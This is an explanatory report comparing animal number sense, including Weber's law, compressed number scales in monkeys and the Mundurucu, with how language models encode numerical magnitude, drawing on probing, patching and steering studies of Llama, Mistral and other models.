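# How neural networks represent magnitude and order compared with animal numerical cognition

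## Background: number sense in animals, number symbols in language models

Numerical cognition is the study of how people and other animals perceive, compare and remember quantities. Many kinds of animals can compare quantities. Lions and hyenas call to or approach a rival group only when their own group is larger, and an undecided baboon tends to go the way that more of its troop favours. In laboratories, insects, fish, reptiles and primates have all picked out the larger of two sets. *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity* (Bryer, Koopman and colleagues, 2022) pooled 49 studies of 672 birds and mammals from 33 species and estimated how finely each species tells amounts apart.

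Large language models learn about numbers mostly from text, by predicting the next word or digit. Since 2023, researchers have been using methods from the study of numerical cognition to test whether these models represent magnitude and order in the same way as brains.

This report distinguishes some terms that people often mix up in everyday speech. Magnitude is how large a quantity is, regardless of format. Numerosity is narrower and means the number of items in a set, as an observer perceives it without number words or digits. Thirteen dots have a numerosity, while the word "thirteen" only names a magnitude. Rank is an item's place in an ordering, such as third tallest, and ordinal position is its place in a sequence as presented, such as third mentioned. In the sentence "Ann is taller than Bea, and Cal is taller than Ann", Cal is first in rank and third in ordinal position.

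Numerosity is hard to isolate in an experiment because a larger set usually covers more area as well. *Columban Simulation Project 2.0* reviews work by Brannon and Terrace that addressed this problem. They trained two rhesus monkeys to put pictures of one, two, three and four elements in order, varying the size, colour and shape of the elements so that only number indicated the order. The monkeys then extended the order to sets of five to nine. In a test of ordinal position reported in *Use of ordinal information by fish*, guppies learned to find either the third or the fifth of twelve identical feeders in a row. The fish that had learned the fifth went to a neighbouring feeder by mistake more often than those that had learned the third.

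### Weber's law and the comparison effects

Under Weber's law, the smallest noticeable difference between two quantities is a fixed proportion of their size. If an animal can barely tell 10 from 12, it can also barely tell 50 from 60, and it will do badly on 50 against 52. This proportion is called the Weber fraction, w, and a smaller w means finer discrimination.

A simple model turns w into predicted accuracy. Suppose that a set of n items produces an internal estimate which varies from one look to the next, following a bell curve centred on n with a standard deviation of w × n. (Noise that grows in proportion to the quantity in this way is called scalar variability.) The animal forms two such estimates and picks the larger. The difference between them also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of w√(n₁² + n₂²), and the animal is right whenever the difference has the correct sign.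 Hence

accuracy = Φ( |n₁ − n₂| / (w √(n₁² + n₂²)) )

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For 10 against 12 with w = 0.15, the square root is 15.6, the fraction is 2 / 2.34 = 0.85, and Φ(0.85) is about 80%. For 50 against 60 the top and the bottom of the fraction both grow fivefold, so the answer does not move. The table adds a few more pairs, and a second column for a much coarser observer.

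| Pair | Accuracy at w = 0.15 | Accuracy at w = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | over 99% | 84% |
| 8 and 9 | 71% | 57% |
| 8 and 10 | 85% | 64% |
| 10 and 12 | 80% | 61% |
| 50 and 60 | 80% | 61% |
| 50 and 52 | 57% | 52% |

Both values of w are realistic. *Symbols and quantities in parietal cortex* (Dehaene, 2007) gives a w of about 0.15 to 0.20 for human adults. In *Basic Math in Monkeys and College Students* (Cantlon and Brannon, 2007), both species added sets of dots, and the best-fitting w was 0.22 for the students and 0.45 for the monkeys. Bryer and colleagues say that someone with a w of 0.2 can "reliably" tell 10 from 12, which slightly overstates the ability, since the formula gives 74% correct answers.

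Individual Weber fractions (w) should be interpreted with some caution. Dietrich, Huber and Nuerk (2015) report in their review of measurement methods, *Methodological aspects to be considered when measuring the approximate number system (ANS)*, that w depends partly on which ratios the experimenter chose, and that scores a week apart correlate at only 0.60 for adults and 0.41 for children.

The table also contains the three effects that researchers look for most often. The distance effect is that two quantities are easier to compare the further apart they are, so 8 against 10 is easier than 8 against 9. The size effect is that two quantities a fixed distance apart are easier to compare when they are smaller, so 1 against 2 is easier than 8 against 9. The ratio effect covers both, since comparisons get harder as the ratio of the two quantities approaches one. In experiments, the effects show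 up in reaction times as well as in errors.

Moyer and Landauer (1967), in *Time required for Judgements of Numerical Inequality*, found that people judge which of two digits is larger faster when the digits are further apart. It was not obvious that this effect should appear with written digits, since an educated adult has no doubt that 9 is more than 8. Moyer and Landauer considered several ways people might make the judgement. People might compare digits as they compare lengths or weights, look up a stored answer for each pair, or compute an answer, for example by counting the steps between the two values. A stored table gives no reason for some pairs to be faster than others, and counting steps should make distant pairs slower. They concluded that people convert digits into something like perceived amounts before comparing them. This result is the reason to look for a distance effect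 in a machine that handles only symbols.

Most researchers attribute the ratio-dependent judgement of sets to an approximate number system, which estimates numerosity without language and has no clear upper limit. The leading candidates for its neural basis are single neurons that respond most to one particular number. Very small sets may involve a different process. People name one to four items quickly and almost without error, an ability called subitizing. According to *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition*, each extra item adds 50 to 80 milliseconds to the response within this range and 250 to 350 milliseconds beyond it, where adults start to count.

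Researchers still dispute whether subitizing needs its own mechanism. In *Evidence for Two Numerical Systems That Are Similar in Humans and Guppies*, Agrillo, Piffer and colleagues (2012) tested students and fish on the same ratios with small and large numbers. In both species, the ratio affected performance for numbers above 4 but not from 1 to 4. But Dehaene points out that animals' performance often changes smoothly across the whole range, and *Kicking the mental number line* (2026) lists several studies with similar findings. Subitizing may be only the precise end of a single scale. With w = 0.15, the formula predicts almost no errors in comparing 1 with 2, so near-perfect performance on very small sets cannot settle the question.

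### How a transformer processes "47"

Before text reaches a transformer, the network design behind current language models, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary. The transformer therefore receives 47 as one or more tokens, not as an amount. Vocabularies differ in how they treat numbers, as Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026) describe in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*. Qwen models and the early Llama models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open-weight GPT models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits. So "47" is two tokens in Qwen and one in Llama 3. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) gives token counts for Claude from September 2026 that fit grouping digits in threes from the left, which would make "47" a single token.

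Each token has an embedding, a list of values that the model learns during training. Before training, the embeddings of "47" and "48" are unrelated. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a further block of computation transforms the result. A token's hidden state is its list of activation values at a given layer, which has a few thousand entries in a mid-sized model. The model uses the last token's hidden state at the top layer to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next.

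Because information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, how a number is split into tokens affects where its magnitude could be found. In Qwen, the hidden state at the "4" of "47" cannot yet reflect the 7. Grouping digits by threes from the left splits "1234" into "123" and "4", so the token "123" stands for 1,230 in that number but for 123 when it appears alone. Dutulescu and colleagues cite evidence that grouping from the left harms arithmetic.

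Training pushes the model to give a high probability to the token that actually came next. The standard measure of error ignores numerical closeness, so if the text has 47, probability given to 46 is penalised as much as probability given to 912. Any sense of magnitude must therefore come indirectly, from the contexts in which numbers appear. Dutulescu and colleagues doubt that this is enough. They ask how often 153 would have to appear in training for a model to learn how it differs from 154, and they argue that similar embeddings do not reliably mean similar values. Their doubt applies most strongly to long or rare numbers. Models are more likely to learn the magnitudes of small, common numbers, which are the ones used in most experiments adapted from psychology.

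### Looking for a number inside a network

A probe is a simple model that researchers train to predict a variable, such as a number's value, from the hidden states at one layer of a network. If it succeeds on examples it wasn't trained on, the variable is decodable at that layer. Researchers usually keep the probe linear (a weighted sum of the activation values) to limit how much it can compute itself.

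Principal components are the directions in which a collection of hidden states varies most. Projecting the states from thousands of dimensions onto the first two or three components gives a plot in which the numbers may lie along a line or a curve. The method is not given the numbers' values, so the researcher has not trained it to produce any order that appears.

Representational similarity analysis measures the distance between a model's hidden states for every pair of numbers, then correlates those distances with the ones a theory predicts. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) compares the predictions of five such theories, including plain numerical difference and difference on a logarithmic scale, with the hidden states of six models.

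Models lack reaction times because a transformer takes the same number of steps over an easy pair of numbers as over a hard one. In *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models*, Shah, Marupudi and colleagues (2023) therefore used a related shortcut. They assumed that the more similar a model's hidden states for two numbers are, the longer a person would take to tell the numbers apart. On that assumption, six small models of the time, including BERT and GPT-2, showed a strong distance effect for the numbers one to nine. The size effect was strong for digits and much weaker for number words. The models did not compare any numbers in this study, so the result describes the arrangement of their hidden states, and the link to behaviour is an assumption.

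Activation patching tests for such a link. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies part of a hidden state from the first run into the second, and lets the second run continue. If the output moves towards the answer for the first input, the copied part influences the answer.

Patching is needed because a probe, which the researcher trains, can find information that the network's later layers do not use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) shows this in a vision transformer trained to count up to ten objects. A vision transformer treats patches of an image as tokens and adds a summary token, from which it gives its answer. By the middle layers, a probe could read the count from the summary token more than 90% of the time, but replacing the token there with one from another image did not change the answer. The swap changed the answer only in the final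 layers. In the middle layers, the tokens for the objects carried only weak traces of the count, but copying one from an image of two objects into an image of one changed the answer from 1 to 2.

The second demonstration comes from arithmetic. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to give a chosen digit of a number N written in base B. The textbook method divides N by B^D, where D is the position of the digit, rounds down, and takes the remainder on division by B. The networks reached 99.8% accuracy, and probes at the token for D recovered the quotient N/B^D almost perfectly (R² = 0.96, where 1 is perfect). Darade and Thorat then replaced what the output positions receive from that token with what they receive in a different problem. No answers changed when the other problem had a different N or B, which changes the quotient, but nearly all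 of them switched when it had a different D. The output positions were therefore taking only the digit position from that token, and the probes' success did not show that the networks follow the textbook method.

The test covers only one route through the network, so the network could still use a quotient elsewhere, though a wider search of the connections found little sign of one. Probes run on the same networks before training could already decode much of the quotient, so a high probe score should be compared with that baseline. Neuroscientists also have to determine whether a signal they can detect is used, since a neuron that responds most to four items may not contribute to the animal's choice.

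### Sets of items and symbols

The main limit on the comparison is that animals in these experiments mostly see or hear sets of items, such as dots, tones or pieces of food, while language models mostly read symbols. A monkey has to extract "about seven" from a scene in which area, density and spacing all vary, so seven dots look different each time. The token "47" is identical every time it appears and names an exact value. If a language model confuses 47 with 48 more readily than with 90, the cause cannot be imprecise perception of the input, as it might be for the monkey.

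Even in one person, comparing sets of objects and comparing number symbols may have little in common. Dehaene listed the difference between how symbols and sets are coded as one of two large unsolved problems in the field. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* cites studies in which people's skill at comparing sets is only weakly related to their skill at comparing number symbols. A language model is therefore closest to Moyer and Landauer's adults comparing two digits, while the closest artificial counterpart to a monkey looking at dots is a vision network like Huang and Chang's.

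Written numerals also affect how numbers are represented in ways that sets of dots could not. The best fit in Cacioli's analysis was a logarithmic scale with an extra jump between 9 and 10, where numbers gain a digit. The jump improved the fit at every layer of the main analysis in all six models, though in Llama 3 the gain was small (the best correlation rose from 0.92 to 0.94). A control boundary at 15 produced no such effect. Llama 3 gives 9 and 10 one token each, so the number of tokens cannot fully explain the jump. Similarly, when people compare two-digit numbers, their reaction times jump at the boundaries between decades.

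## The compressed number scale and whether models use it

A logarithmic scale spaces numbers by their ratios, so 1 and 2 are as far apart as 50 and 100, and large numbers are crowded together. Gustav Fechner proposed in 1860 that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* reports that a logarithmic scale also best fit the hidden states of six language models. A model could have such a scale without it affecting the model's answers, and the evidence for an effect is much weaker than the evidence for the scale.

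### Two scales that predict the same choices

The usual accuracy formula, with w√(n₁² + n₂²) in its denominator, assumes a linear scale with scalar variability. Fechner's proposal puts the compression in the scale and leaves the noise alone. Estimates centre on log n, and their standard deviation σ is the same for every number. Then

accuracy = Φ( |ln n₁ − ln n₂| / (σ√2) )

The logarithmic version also yields Weber's law, because the difference between two logarithms depends only on the ratio of the numbers. For 10 against 12, it gives 80% accuracy with σ = 0.15, the same as the linear version with w = 0.15. For 1 against 2 at a coarser setting of 0.45, the logarithmic version gives 86% and the linear one 84%. An experimenter who records only which of two sets an animal picks can therefore hardly tell the scales apart.

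Errors in a matching task are more informative. In *Coding of Cognitive Magnitude*, Nieder and Miller (2003) showed two rhesus monkeys a display of dots for 0.8 seconds and, after a one-second delay, a second display. The monkeys earned juice by releasing a lever when both displays had the same number of dots. For each sample number, the share of trials on which a monkey accepted each test number forms a curve that peaks at the sample number. A linear scale with scalar variability makes this curve symmetric on an ordinary axis. A logarithmic scale with constant noise makes it symmetric on a logarithmic axis, so on an ordinary axis it falls more slowly above the sample number than below it. Under the logarithmic scale, a monkey that has just seen 4 dots would accept 6 more readily than 2.

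Nieder and Miller fitted a bell curve to the humps on each of four axes and used the quality of the fit to measure their symmetry. They did the same for neurons in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex. Of 352 neurons, 131 responded selectively to the number of dots while the sample was on the screen, and 111 did so during the delay. The table gives the average fits (r², where 1 is perfect).

| Axis | Monkeys' choices | Neurons, sample on screen | Neurons, delay |
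|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Power 0.5 (square root) | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Power 0.33 (about a cube root) | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Logarithmic | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

Every compressed scale fits the data better than the linear one. The cube root fits the monkeys' choices as well as the logarithm does, so their behaviour supports compression in general more than the logarithm in particular. Nieder and Miller describe the differences in fit as consistent but small, and they point out that a bell curve would fit fairly well even on the wrong scale.

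They also compared the lower and upper thresholds, which a logarithmic scale puts at equal ratios from the sample. If a monkey can just tell 3 dots from 4, the upper threshold for 4 should be 4 × 4/3, or about 5.3, whereas a symmetric hump on a linear axis would put it at 5. The monkeys' Weber fractions averaged 0.37 below the sample and 0.33 above it. Given the fraction below, a logarithmic scale predicts 0.37 above and a symmetric linear hump predicts 0.27, so the measured value falls between the two, somewhat nearer the logarithmic prediction.

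The neurons' response curves were already skewed towards larger numbers while the dots were visible, and the delay added no further compression. The curves were also about 1.5 times as wide as the monkeys' behavioural curves at every number. The neurons and the behaviour therefore seem to share a scale in these monkeys, but Nieder and Miller recorded the neurons without altering their activity, so they could not show that the neurons drive the monkeys' choices. *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* (Nieder, 2020) reports the same skew in crows and people.

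### Where people put numbers on a line

The Mundurucu are an indigenous Amazonian people whose language has few number words. In *Log or Linear?* (2008), Dehaene, Izard and colleagues showed 33 Mundurucu adults and children a line on a screen with one dot at its left end and ten dots at its right. After two training trials, which covered only the ends, the participants pointed to where other numbers belonged. The numbers came as sets of dots, sequences of tones, Mundurucu words or Portuguese words.

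The participants put larger numbers further right, but they put 3 or 4 in the middle of the line. The midpoint of 1 to 10 is 5.5 on a linear scale and about 3.2 (√10) on a logarithmic one. American adults evenly spaced number words and sets of up to ten dots, which they could count, but they compressed the scale for sets of 10 to 100 dots and for tones.

Schooling changed the placements only for Portuguese numerals, which the most educated Mundurucu participants spaced evenly while still compressing Mundurucu numerals and dots. One person can therefore place the same quantities on two different scales, depending on how they are presented. Dehaene and colleagues suggest that measuring things and practising addition may teach people the even spacing, because both treat consecutive numbers as equally far apart.

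Pointing is an indirect measure of an internal scale. Cantlon and colleagues objected that a linear scale with scalar variability could also produce the placements. In *Response to Comment on "log or linear?"* (2009), Dehaene's group conceded that the placements may not reflect people's subjective scale, but argued that the rival account needs problematic extra assumptions. Researchers can measure the spacing of a language model's hidden states directly, but they must still show that the spacing affects the output.

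The human results also give no simple prediction for a system that reads numerals. Educated adults place numerals evenly on a line, but Moyer and Landauer found that they are slower to compare digits that are close in value. A model with compressed numerals would resemble these adults in how it compares numerals but not in how it places them on a line.

### Probes, spacing and the length of numbers

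Early evidence on models came from *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models*, which tested for distance and size effects using the digits and number words for 1 to 9. It also used multidimensional scaling, which places items so that the distances between them match a given set of distances as closely as possible. The researchers placed each model's nine numbers on a single line and correlated the positions with the logarithms of the numbers. The average correlation was 0.56, and GPT-2 with digits reached 0.83. These correlations are weak evidence about compression, because even an evenly spaced line would have scored 0.95. The numbers 2 and 9 fit the logarithmic scale worst, and in GPT-2 the 9 landed far beyond the 8.

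The two scales are easier to tell apart over a wider range of numbers. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, gave Llama 2 and Mistral 7B addition problems with numbers of two to ten digits. They trained linear probes to recover the numbers from the hidden states, and the probes' predictions correlated strongly with the true values at every layer.

Their probes predicted the base-2 logarithm of each number, because the raw values cover too wide a range for stable regression. A probe that succeeds at this has found a logarithmic scale, a direction along which each doubling of the number moves the hidden state by the same amount, although the paper's title suggests an evenly spaced scale.

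Much of the apparent dispute over whether models represent numbers "linearly" comes from two uses of the word. It can mean that a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of activation values, can recover the number, or that the scale has even spacing. Neither property implies the other. If a hidden state held n in one entry and log n in another, one linear probe would recover n perfectly and a second would recover log n. Zhu and colleagues tested for linearity by training small neural networks as probes, and these did no better than the weighted sums. That result concerns how a later layer could read the value and does not establish how the numbers are spaced.

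The recovered values were also rough. At every layer, fewer than half of the predictions fell within 1% of the true number. In the first layer of Llama 2 7B, numbers of the same length got much the same estimate, so the predictions formed flat bands. By layer 10 the bands were gone and the predictions closely matched the true numbers. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that the model first estimates a number from its length and then refines the estimate.

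AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, measured the spacing between numbers in the hidden states of six models. They prompted each model with short lists in which each number equals itself, and took the hidden state at the last equals sign, where the model has to repeat the final number. The first group of numbers ran from 1 to 20, the second contained forty numbers around 100, the third forty around 1,000, and so on. They reduced each hidden state to a position on a line, averaged the positions within each group, and estimated the factor β by which the gap between neighbouring groups grows from one pair of groups to the next.

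On an evenly spaced scale, the gaps between 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 are 90, 900 and 9,000. Each gap is 10 times the previous one, so β is 10. On a logarithmic scale the gaps are all equal and β is 1. A β below 1 means the scale compresses large numbers more than a logarithm does. For a scale that follows a power of the number, n^p, β equals 10^p. The square-root axis that Nieder and Miller tried has a β of about 3.2, and a cube-root axis has a β of about 2.2.

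AlQuabeh and colleagues obtained the line in two ways: from the first principal component, which is computed without the numbers' values, and from partial least squares, which finds the direction that best predicts those values. As a control, they repeated the analysis with strings of random letters that matched the numbers in length. In the table, "order" is the rank correlation between an item's position on the line and its value, where 1 is perfect order.

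| Model | Principal component: order | Principal component: β | Partial least squares: order | Partial least squares: β | Letter strings, principal component: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 1.15 | 0.11 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 4.65 | 0.89 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 2.62 | 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 0.88 | 14.87 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 0.93 | 2.00 | 0.56 |
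| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.93 | 1.33 | 0.91 | 1.93 | 0.57 |

With principal components, β runs from 0.54 to 1.33, which is close to logarithmic or more compressed. Llama 3.1's value here means little because its numbers were barely in order. With partial least squares, β runs from 1.15 to 14.87. AlQuabeh and colleagues attribute the difference to the method's target, the raw values. Partial least squares favours whichever direction tracks those values, which distorts the natural spacing of the states. Five of the six values are still well below 10, and the exception, Mistral's 14.87, has a standard deviation of 8.28.

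The letter strings have no magnitude, yet in Pythia and Mistral they lined up by length almost as well as the numbers did by value. With partial least squares, their order scores were between 0.81 and 0.93 in all six models. The groups of numbers sit around powers of ten, so the average number of digits rises by about one from each group to the next. A model that encoded only length would therefore have a β of about 1 and look logarithmic. The first component did capture more of the variation among numbers (31 to 60%) than among letter strings (16 to 24%). This supports a dominant number line in the models, but it does not show that magnitude rather than length sets the spacing.

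### Spacing, answers and interventions in the same models

Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, separated length from magnitude and tested behaviour in the same models. The preregistered study focused on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Cacioli later added Qwen 2.5 7B as an exploratory check.

Cacioli gave each model 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, each in five short carrier sentences. He averaged the hidden states for each number over the sentences, measured the distance between every pair of numbers, and compared the 325 distances with three predictions: plain differences, differences between logarithms, and differences between powers of the numbers with a free exponent. At Llama's best layers, logarithmic differences explained 83 to 88% of the variation in the distances, while plain differences explained 14 to 32%. Plain differences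 did not give the best fit at any layer in the upper half of either main model. Logarithmic differences also fit better than plain differences in Qwen, though less closely than in Llama.

The free exponent, known as the Stevens exponent, was about 0.01 in all three models. An exponent of 1 would mean even spacing, and the scale becomes logarithmic as the exponent approaches zero. Cacioli notes that this compression is stronger than in any human sense, where exponents range from about 0.33 for brightness to 3.5 for electric shock. The comparison is loose, because the human exponents come from people's reports of how strong a stimulus feels, while 0.01 describes distances between hidden states. Nieder and Miller's neurons are a closer counterpart, and a logarithmic scale fitted their data best too.

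Log magnitude alone accounted for 55 to 63% of the variation in distances and the number of digits for 8 to 15%, so length mattered less than the letter strings might suggest. Word frequency did not explain the result either. Cacioli matched the numbers with 26 nouns to which the model assigned about the same probability, and the distances between the nouns followed their meanings rather than their frequency. The method cannot distinguish a logarithm from other smooth curves that flatten as numbers grow, and Cacioli claims only that the compression is roughly logarithmic.

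Cacioli says the finding resolves a contradiction between AlQuabeh's group, who found compression, and Zhu's group, who, according to Cacioli, found that their probes worked better with linear targets than with logarithmic ones. But Zhu's group used logarithmic targets throughout, so the two groups' results conflict less than Cacioli supposes.

#### Comparing quantities

In the behavioural test, Cacioli asked the models which of two differently worded quantities was larger, such as "three dozen" or "twenty-eight", so that they could not answer by reading digits from left to right. Llama was right 78.5% of the time, and its accuracy rose from 75.2% when the larger quantity was 5% larger than the smaller to 89.2% when it was three times as large. Cacioli estimated Llama's Weber fraction at 0.20, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.36. Mistral's was 0.53, and its accuracy followed the absolute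 difference between the quantities more closely than their ratio. Qwen's was 0.18, with an interval from 0.04 to 1.53.

Cacioli takes Weber fractions of 0.10 to 0.25 as the human range, which includes Llama and Qwen but not Mistral, at 0.53. However, the human range depends on the task. Nieder gives a Weber fraction of 0.55, close to Mistral's, for people who matched sets of 4 to 30 dots without time to count, and the same figure for monkeys.

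A more serious difficulty is that Llama's accuracy does not follow the curve its Weber fraction implies. With w = 0.20, the standard formula predicts 57% correct for a 5% difference and almost 100% for a threefold difference. Llama did much better than predicted on the close pairs and worse on the easy ones. It probably calculated the exact values in some cases, which helps with close pairs, and misread an expression in others, which causes errors however far apart the quantities are. Neither process involves confusing two quantities because their magnitudes are similar.

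Llama and Qwen compared ordinary digits correctly 99.9% of the time. Mistral scored 50% because it picked its answer by position. Cacioli concludes that Mistral has the scale but cannot use it to produce an answer. But Llama and Mistral both scored above 97% in the patching experiment, which used a different set of digit comparisons, so the wording or layout of the question may better explain Mistral's failure. The version of Llama without instruction tuning also scored 50% on the worded quantities, although its hidden states had the same compressed spacing. It could not follow the instruction, so its score is weak evidence about its ability to judge magnitude.

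Cacioli also tested durations and physical distances. The hidden states again fitted a logarithmic scale, but Llama and Mistral performed at chance when asked which of two amounts was larger. These questions mixed units, for example "1 year" and "200 days", so a model had to convert before comparing. Equal amounts in different units turned out to have dissimilar hidden states. Cacioli had planned to switch to a single unit in that case but never ran that version, so the chance scores may reflect failed conversion. The dissimilarity also weakens the claim of a scale for durations, since the hidden states for "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" were less similar than those for different durations in the same unit.

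#### Pushing the hidden states

To test whether the scale influences comparisons, Cacioli trained a probe to predict log magnitude, then moved the hidden states along the probe's direction while the model compared two quantities expressed in words. At layer 5 of Llama, where the logarithmic fit is still modest, this shifted the probability of the answer by 0.028 on average, about four times the effect of moving them in a random direction. At layer 23, where the fit is strongest, the effect was only 1.2 times that of a random direction. In Mistral, the shift in probability also fell, from 0.011 at layer 13 to 0.001 at layer 22.

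The reported shift at Llama's layer 23 is 0.001 in the results table but 0.011 in the discussion. If the larger figure is right, the effect is still more than a third of that in the early layer, but only slightly larger than the 0.009 produced by random directions of the same size. Either way, the effect at layer 23 is hardly specific to magnitude.

This is weak evidence that late layers don't use the scale. A hidden state in Llama has 4,096 entries and the probe had only 26 numbers to fit, so it could fit them perfectly along many directions. Cacioli checked that the chosen direction roughly agrees with the first principal component, but did not test other directions. The late layers could also use magnitude in a way that a push along one straight direction does not disturb. The early effect is easier to interpret, since something did change, but it is small, at less than three percentage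 points in a model that got 78.6% of the comparisons right.

### Directions that change the reported amount

Effects are larger in experiments where a model states an amount instead of choosing between two. Zhu and colleagues took the direction their probe had learned for the answer to a sum and added it to Mistral's hidden states at the end of the prompt and at each token of the answer. When they did this across six middle layers, the model's answer increased in up to 73% of cases. They counted any increase as a success, so the result shows that adding the direction can raise the answer, but not by how much.

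As the model reads a number from left to right, a probe can recover the value so far, so the hidden state at the 7 in 5678 carries 567. Zhu and colleagues had the model add 5678 and 1234, and patched the state at the 7, replacing it with the state at the same position in 9999. The answer changed from 6,912 to 6,932, as if the first number had been 5698. If the model had used the magnitude that a probe can read at that position, the answer should have changed by thousands. For exact addition, the model evidently used only the digit from that position.

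Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, asked Llama 2 13B for quantities that did not appear in the prompt, such as the philosopher Karl Popper's birth year. They took the hidden state at the end of the name and used partial least squares to find directions in it that predict the model's answer. For 1,000 well-known people, seven directions explained 91% of the variation in birth years. Death years, populations, latitudes and longitudes were also predictable, but elevations were much less so.

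Heinzerling and Inui then pushed the hidden states along one direction at a time. Without this intervention, the model correctly dated Popper's birth to 1902. Increasing pushes along the first direction changed the answer to 1929, 1932 and 1941. With pushes the opposite way, the answer went to 1887 and 1882, then fell abruptly to 1619 before returning to the nineteenth century. The model's unedited answer for the population of the German town of Zittau was 40,000. Negative pushes lowered it to 25,000 and then 12,000, while positive ones raised it to 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion. The last two figures are close to the populations of China and the world, so the model may have been switching to familiar numbers rather than moving along a scale.

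The experiment gives good evidence that the order of amounts in hidden states affects what the model reports, but almost no evidence about their spacing. Heinzerling and Inui scored success with a rank correlation, which ignores the size of each step, and the model's answers stayed the same over long stretches before jumping. Birth years would be a poor test of compression in any case, because a logarithm is almost a straight line between 1800 and 2000. AlQuabeh and colleagues suggest that some researchers have found models' number scales to be linear because they tested narrow ranges like this one.

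El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, applied the same combination of partial least squares and patching to comparisons between numeric properties. They conclude that models make these comparisons in linear subspaces, which are small sets of directions like those Heinzerling and Inui found. This brings the causal evidence closer to the tasks psychologists give people and animals. But "linear" again describes how a model could read the values, and both compressed and evenly spaced scales can lie along a straight line.

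### Distances between years

The clearest case of compression in a model's answers concerns dates. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Other Mind*, asked 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models ranged from a one-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o. The larger ones rated years as more alike the further they lay from the present, in either direction.

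Li and colleagues compared three predictors of these ratings. The first was the difference between the logarithms of the two years, and the second was the number of character edits needed to turn one year into the other. The third used the logarithm of each year's distance from 2025, taking the difference between these logarithms for two years on the same side of 2025 and their sum for years on opposite sides. On a plain logarithmic scale, 1600 and 1610 are slightly further apart than 2010 and 2020, but on the scale centred on 2025, the recent pair is about 46 times as far apart as the old one.

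The scale centred on 2025 fitted best in most models. When the researchers called 1874 and every other item a "number" instead of a "year", the plain logarithmic scale fitted best in most models. The scale therefore depends on whether the model treats the digits as a year or a number. Probes showed a similar change within the network. The early layers mainly encoded the plain logarithmic distance, and the distance centred on 2025 became stronger in later layers.

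Li and colleagues fixed the reference year at 2025 because letting it vary gave results they could not interpret. As a check, they looked for where on the calendar each model rated neighbouring years as least similar. This was 2010 for Llama 3.1 70B, 2020 for the largest Qwen and 2024 for GPT-4o. These results support a reference point in the recent past but do not establish its exact year. Three separate text-embedding models also placed distant years close together, so some of the pattern probably comes from how people write about different periods.

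These ratings are outputs, so they are better evidence of behaviour than distances between hidden states. But rating similarity is a different task from judging magnitude. Someone can reasonably rate 1600 and 1610 as more alike than 2010 and 2020 while knowing that both pairs are ten years apart.

### Compression without confusion

How well an observer can tell two numbers apart depends on the gap between them on the internal scale divided by the noise. A logarithmic scale sets the gap but not the noise. Under the formula for that scale, an observer with noise of σ = 0.15 is right about 57% of the time on 50 against 52. With the same compression and σ = 0.01, the observer is right more than 99% of the time. Llama's 99.9% accuracy on pairs of digits is what one would expect from compressed spacing with very little noise, or from a comparison that does not use the compressed scale at all. A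 model can therefore have a compressed scale without the frequent confusion between neighbouring large numbers seen in monkeys.

A compressed number scale does not imply that a model has lost information about large numbers. If the values on the scale are precise enough, later layers can recover the original number, just as exponentiation undoes a logarithm. Testing whether they do requires examining those layers, because distances between hidden states cannot show it.

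The distance measurements support the narrower conclusion that models from several families, trained mostly on text, arrange numerals more by ratio than by difference. In Cacioli's models, the number of digits explains only a small part of this. The interventions also show that some directions in a hidden state raise or lower the amount a model reports. None of these interventions changed the spacing of the numbers while preserving their order, which would be necessary to show that a model's errors follow from the compression. Weber-like errors would also require a source of noise, but a transformer computes essentially the same hidden states each time it reads the same text.

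## Why the scale is compressed, and where the noise comes from

Weber's law in animals has two long-standing explanations. Stanislas Dehaene favours a logarithmic scale on which every number has the same amount of noise. John Gibbon proposed an evenly spaced scale for timing, with scalar variability, meaning that noise grows in proportion to magnitude. Charles Gallistel and Rochel Gelman later proposed the same for number. A researcher who looks for animal-like noise in a language model therefore has to know which account they are testing.

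### Telling the two accounts apart

When 10 is compared with 12 and the noise is 0.15, the gap between the two numbers is 0.86 times the noise in their difference on the logarithmic account and 0.85 times on the linear one. These values are close because taking logarithms turns the linear account into the logarithmic one. Adding a small amount x to n raises ln n by about x/n, so an estimate with a standard deviation of w × n has a logarithm with a standard deviation of about w, whatever n is. Taking logarithms also never changes which of two estimates is larger.

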